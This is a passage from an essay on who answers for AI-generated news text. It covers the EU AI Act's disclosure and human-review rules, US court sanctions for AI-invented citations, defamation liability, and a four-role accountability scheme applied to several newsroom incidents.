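The EU's AI Act gives publishers a legal reason to have people review AI-generated text. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required anyone who uses AI professionally to disclose when they have used it to generate or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 (2026) give the example of a newspaper website's AI-generated summary of a story about a town council's decision. That would cover an AI-generated summary of the pool story.

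The Commission sets a fairly high standard for the exemption. A reviewer with relevant knowledge has to examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. A spelling check doesn't count, and neither does having an editorial policy or getting quick approval from someone who hasn't engaged with the content. The exemption also lapses if AI substantively changes the text after sign-off.

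That last condition matters because approving one version shows little about the next. An editor who approves the original pool story and then lets a model produce five versions of it has reviewed only one of the six texts. Yu and colleagues had language models adapt 12 news articles for five kinds of reader. The versions kept each article's main idea but only about 75% of the information the researchers had marked as essential. Explicit instructions to preserve the meaning raised this by only about five percentage points.

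A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The rule may be hard to enforce, though, because a regulator who suspects that nobody read an article may find no record of whether anyone did. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), which companies can sign to show that they comply, lets established media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must name who holds editorial responsibility and describe how they organise review, but needn't document the review of individual texts.

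Article 50(4) also concerns only the label. A publisher can comply by labelling a false quotation as AI-generated, and if an editor reviewed the quotation carefully but missed the error, it may not need a label. The law does require that readers can find someone to contact, and the Commission wants the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility to be easy to find. That can be the publishing company, so the law doesn't make the individual reviewer answerable for the false claim.

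The European Commission's *Article 14* goes further in setting out what a human overseer needs, but it applies only to *high-risk* AI systems, such as certain tools used in hiring, policing or medical devices. Ordinary newsroom writing tools are not normally among them. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. McClatchy's reporters had no equivalent power over an article.

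For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article bars anyone from acting on an identification until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. *Rolling Stone*'s checker would not have met the authority requirement. Two people who compare the same blurred photograph with the same database entry may still make the same mistake. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do great harm.

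The Article 14 duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains.

### Lawyers who signed invented citations

American courts have had more practice than newsrooms at holding a named person to account for AI text. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer Steven Schwartz researched a brief with ChatGPT, which supplied court decisions that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking the decisions. The judge fined the two men and their firm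 a total of $5,000, largely because they had stood by the decisions after the other side and the court questioned them.

LoDuca was in much the same position as an editor who approves a reporter's draft on trust. His signature made him answerable, and the rule also makes the firm jointly responsible for a violation by one of its lawyers, unless the circumstances are exceptional.

*Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) more closely resembles the reading list case. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who put its contents into a brief without knowing where they came from. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 were wrong. A court-appointed official ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 but chose not to penalise the individual lawyers. Making the firm pay gives its partners, who control training and workload,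 a reason to set up a check.

Sanctions have not ended the problem. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred cases worldwide in which courts had dealt with material invented by AI. There might have been many more without the sanctions, so the count doesn't show that signatures are useless. But these lawyers had a clear personal duty and could lose their licences, and many still didn't look up the cases they cited. A newsroom shouldn't expect a named approver to solve the problem alone.

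### Who can be sued

A person harmed by a false claim may sue for defamation, and can often sue several people at once. English law holds the author, editor and commercial publisher of a statement primarily responsible for it. Others, such as printers, have a defence if they took reasonable care and had no reason to think they were contributing to a defamatory statement.

To win a defamation suit in the United States, a public figure must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it, while a private person usually has to prove only carelessness. Failing to check a statement is generally not enough for a public figure to win. This could discourage publishers from checking AI text, since one that never examines it could be safer from some lawsuits than one whose checker wrote a doubt in the margin.

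A jury can also hold a writer liable for more than the publisher. In 2016 a federal jury in Virginia awarded $3 million to Nicole Eramo, the university dean criticised in "A Rape on Campus". It held the writer, Sabrina Rubin Erdely, liable for $2 million and *Rolling Stone* and its owner liable for $1 million, although the editor had made most of the decisions that let the story through.

Suing the developer of an AI model is harder. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzling money. The journalist soon discovered the error and never published the claim. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him, partly because the journalist could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, given the chatbot's warnings and his own knowledge. A newspaper that had printed the claim could hardly have used that defence,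 since its readers would not have seen the warnings. One state court's ruling doesn't settle the matter elsewhere, but newsrooms would be unwise to assume that the developer will pay.

Many American states protect a newspaper that reprints a story from a reputable news agency if the newspaper had no reason to doubt it. Courts would have to decide whether that protection covers a supplement full of AI text. As the *Sun-Times* case becomes better known, other newspapers will find it harder to claim that they had no reason for doubt.

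### Four roles, tested on three incidents

The separate duties can be assigned to four roles:

- The *author* puts the text together and must have a record for every claim.
- The *approver* checks the claims the story depends on and can refuse to publish it.
- The *owner of the tool and workflow* chooses the AI tool, sets the number of stories and decides what gets checked.
- The *publisher* puts its name on the result, corrects it and pays for the harm.

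The first three roles should each go to a named person rather than to a group like "the digital team," so that people know whom to call about a false claim. The table assigns the roles in the incidents at Ars Technica, the *Sacramento Bee* and the *Sun-Times*.

| Role | Shambaugh quotation | Swalwell article | Reading list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Edwards, who did not compare the quotation with the blog | Whoever ran the tool on the original story | Buscaglia, who did not look up the titles |
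| Approver | Not publicly identified | Nobody with a clear power to refuse, though reporters reviewed the text | Nobody at the newspaper, and unclear at King Features |
| Owner of the tool and workflow | Whoever decides how the site checks quotations | The McClatchy executives who chose the tool and wanted more stories | Whoever arranged to print inserts unread |
| Publisher | Retracted the story and apologised | Removed the sentence without a correction | Removed the section and did not charge subscribers |

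At Ars Technica, this way of assigning responsibility leaves most of it with Edwards, because he chose the tools himself and his employer's policy was against publishing what they produced. The result is useful because it shows that the scheme doesn't always move blame upwards, which would be as unfair as always moving it down. But Ars Technica did not say publicly whether anyone else was supposed to open a blog post that the story cited. If an editor was, that editor shares the fault, and if nobody was, the person who designed the workflow should change it.

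The assignment changes the result more for the Swalwell article. The reporters gathered the facts but did not put the new text together, so they were not its author. They were not its approver either, because they could not refuse it. The person who ran the tool would have had to trace each sentence about an accuser to an interview, with the reporters' help. The executives would have to explain why they had assured staff that the tool would not alter facts, and why the people who knew the material best had no veto.

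The reading list had an author, and two newspapers published it, but nobody could be identified as having approved it. Under the assignment, someone at the *Sun-Times* would have had to sign the supplement before it went to the printer. That person might have signed on trust, as LoDuca did. But they would have had a reason to ask who had edited it, and King Features might have struggled to answer.

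This assignment of roles works less well in a very small newsroom. If one person writes a story with AI, approves it and decides how much to publish, she holds three of the four roles and nobody checks her work. The publisher can put out fewer stories, pay an outside editor to read the riskiest ones, or tell readers that nobody else has checked the text.

The company that made the AI model has no role in the table. Even if the *Times* reporter had checked the Poilievre quotation, the fault in the tool would still have been there for the next reporter. Only the supplier can fix a fault like that, but the owner of the workflow can report it and turn off the feature in the meantime.
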